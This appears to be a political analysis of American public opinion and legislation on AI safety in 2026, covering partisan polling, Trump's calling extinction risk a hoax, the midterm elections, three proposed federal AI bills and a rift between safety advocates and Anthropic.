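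There is little evidence that the public had turned against the warnings. Most of the resistance came from the president, his advisers and a few large donors, as the theory of elite-led mobilization would predict. But the theory also assumes that leaders have existing opponents to mobilize, and opponents of AI safety are hard to find. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just after the first hoax posts. Asked to choose between safety and innovation in AI, 73 percent of Republicans put safety first and 18 percent innovation. Although 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's presidency, only 40 percent approved of how he was handling AI policy, and another 42 percent weren't sure.

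"Safety" is an appealing word that could mean anything from protecting children to preventing extinction, so the 73 percent is weak evidence of support for any particular law. The uncertainty about Trump's policy matters more, because undecided Republicans are the most likely to follow a cue from their leader.

### Why the parties moved apart

The best evidence on how opinion has divided comes from YouGov's 2023 and 2026 figures on concern about AI ending humanity. In 2023 liberals were less worried than conservatives by three points, but by 2026 they were more worried by 17. Liberals' growing concern accounts for 19 points of that 20-point change, while conservatives' concern barely changed.

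Trump's posts almost certainly did not cause this gap. YouGov had published its figures by 15 September, the day after his first post, so it must have done most or all of its interviews before then. In a YouGov survey from February and March, Democrats were already nine points more likely than Republicans to fear that some technology would end the human race. The table compares these polls with those taken around the time of the posts.

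| Poll | What the figures measure | Democrats or liberals | Republicans or conservatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% | 45% |
| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | 46% | 37% |
| YouGov, published by 15 September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% | 44% |
| New York Times/Siena, published 15 September 2026 | Oppose data centres for AI | 75% | 47% |
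| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September 2026 | Put safety before innovation | 80% | 73% |
| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | Call the risks of AI very serious | 53% | 29% |

The last row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which found a 24-point gap after Trump's posts. Because its question differed from the earlier ones, these figures don't show whether the posts widened the divide. Asking the 2023 question again would be a better test. If Republicans are following Trump, conservatives' concern should fall well below 44 percent.

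Liberals may have been reacting to Trump long before he mentioned a hoax. Axios reports that OpenAI's reputation was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in this year's Axios Harris survey. In between, Trump took office and embraced the industry. As with climate change, a prominent champion on one side seems to have pushed the other side away. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm their careers and wages, which could have made them more willing to believe other bad news about it.

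The party gap in Anthropic's reputation was only one point before the memo, which makes the company a useful case to watch. If Republicans come to dislike Anthropic much more than Democrats do, while views of its competitors stay about the same, the attacks on it probably worked.

Among the 2026 polls in the table, the gap is smallest when voters choose between safety and innovation in general. It might be much larger if they had to choose between safety and staying ahead of China. Phyllis Schlafly defeated the Equal Rights Amendment by shifting the argument from the principle to its consequences. Opponents of AI regulation could probably do the same, and might gain more that way than by alleging a hoax.

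### The midterms and the three bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as issues that candidates of both parties had campaigned on, but does not list extinction. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the publication Transformer, concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety ones did well.

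Voters had not thought of AI as a Democratic issue, either. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in September they trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle it, the only good result for Republicans in the New York Times and Siena poll. The election therefore gave the movement friendlier committee chairs but not a mandate. In the June poll, only 6 percent of voters had ranked AI among their top two issues, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing that result, told The Argument he worried that it would take a crisis to change it.

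By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major plans to regulate the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require of companies.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
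| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

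Members of Congress have proposed government approval for new models two years after a Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, which suggests the Overton window has shifted a long way. But none of the three bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. A bill also needs Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. If every senator votes, an override takes 67 of them, so a good number of Republicans would have to defy a president who has called the danger a hoax.

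The difficulty of passing federal laws also protects the movement's existing gains. SB 53 stays in force while Congress is deadlocked, and the industry needs Democratic votes to get its ban on state rules. Trump might also try to satisfy worried voters without regulating anyone. In his post of 19 September, he promised a new AI czar and an "AI Force" modelled on the Space Force. Ronald Reagan answered the freeze campaign with arms talks and a missile shield, but he also conceded that nuclear war had to be prevented. Trump has made a similar concession harder for himself by calling the risk of extinction a hoax.

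### The split over Anthropic

Trump's allies treat Anthropic as the centre of the safety movement, but a large part of the movement has turned against the company. On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, published a new one calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers object that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In its newsletter *AISN #86*, the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so their agreement about Anthropic does not extend to what the government should do.

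They also disagree about legislation. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could have blocked a model only after convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that part was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it. The bill is better evidence for the charge of regulatory capture than anything in the memo on effective altruism, though a company that wants a single national rule may just want to avoid complying with 50 state ones.

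The split makes it harder to portray the warnings as Anthropic's marketing, since many of the people issuing them are attacking the company just as it tries to sell shares. But the split could hurt advocates when Congress starts to bargain. A bill that Trump might sign would probably look more like Anthropic's draft than like the SAFE AI Act, and some advocates would want to accept it. If the bill overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act in exchange for a federal power that is hard to use, they would give up their most durable gains.
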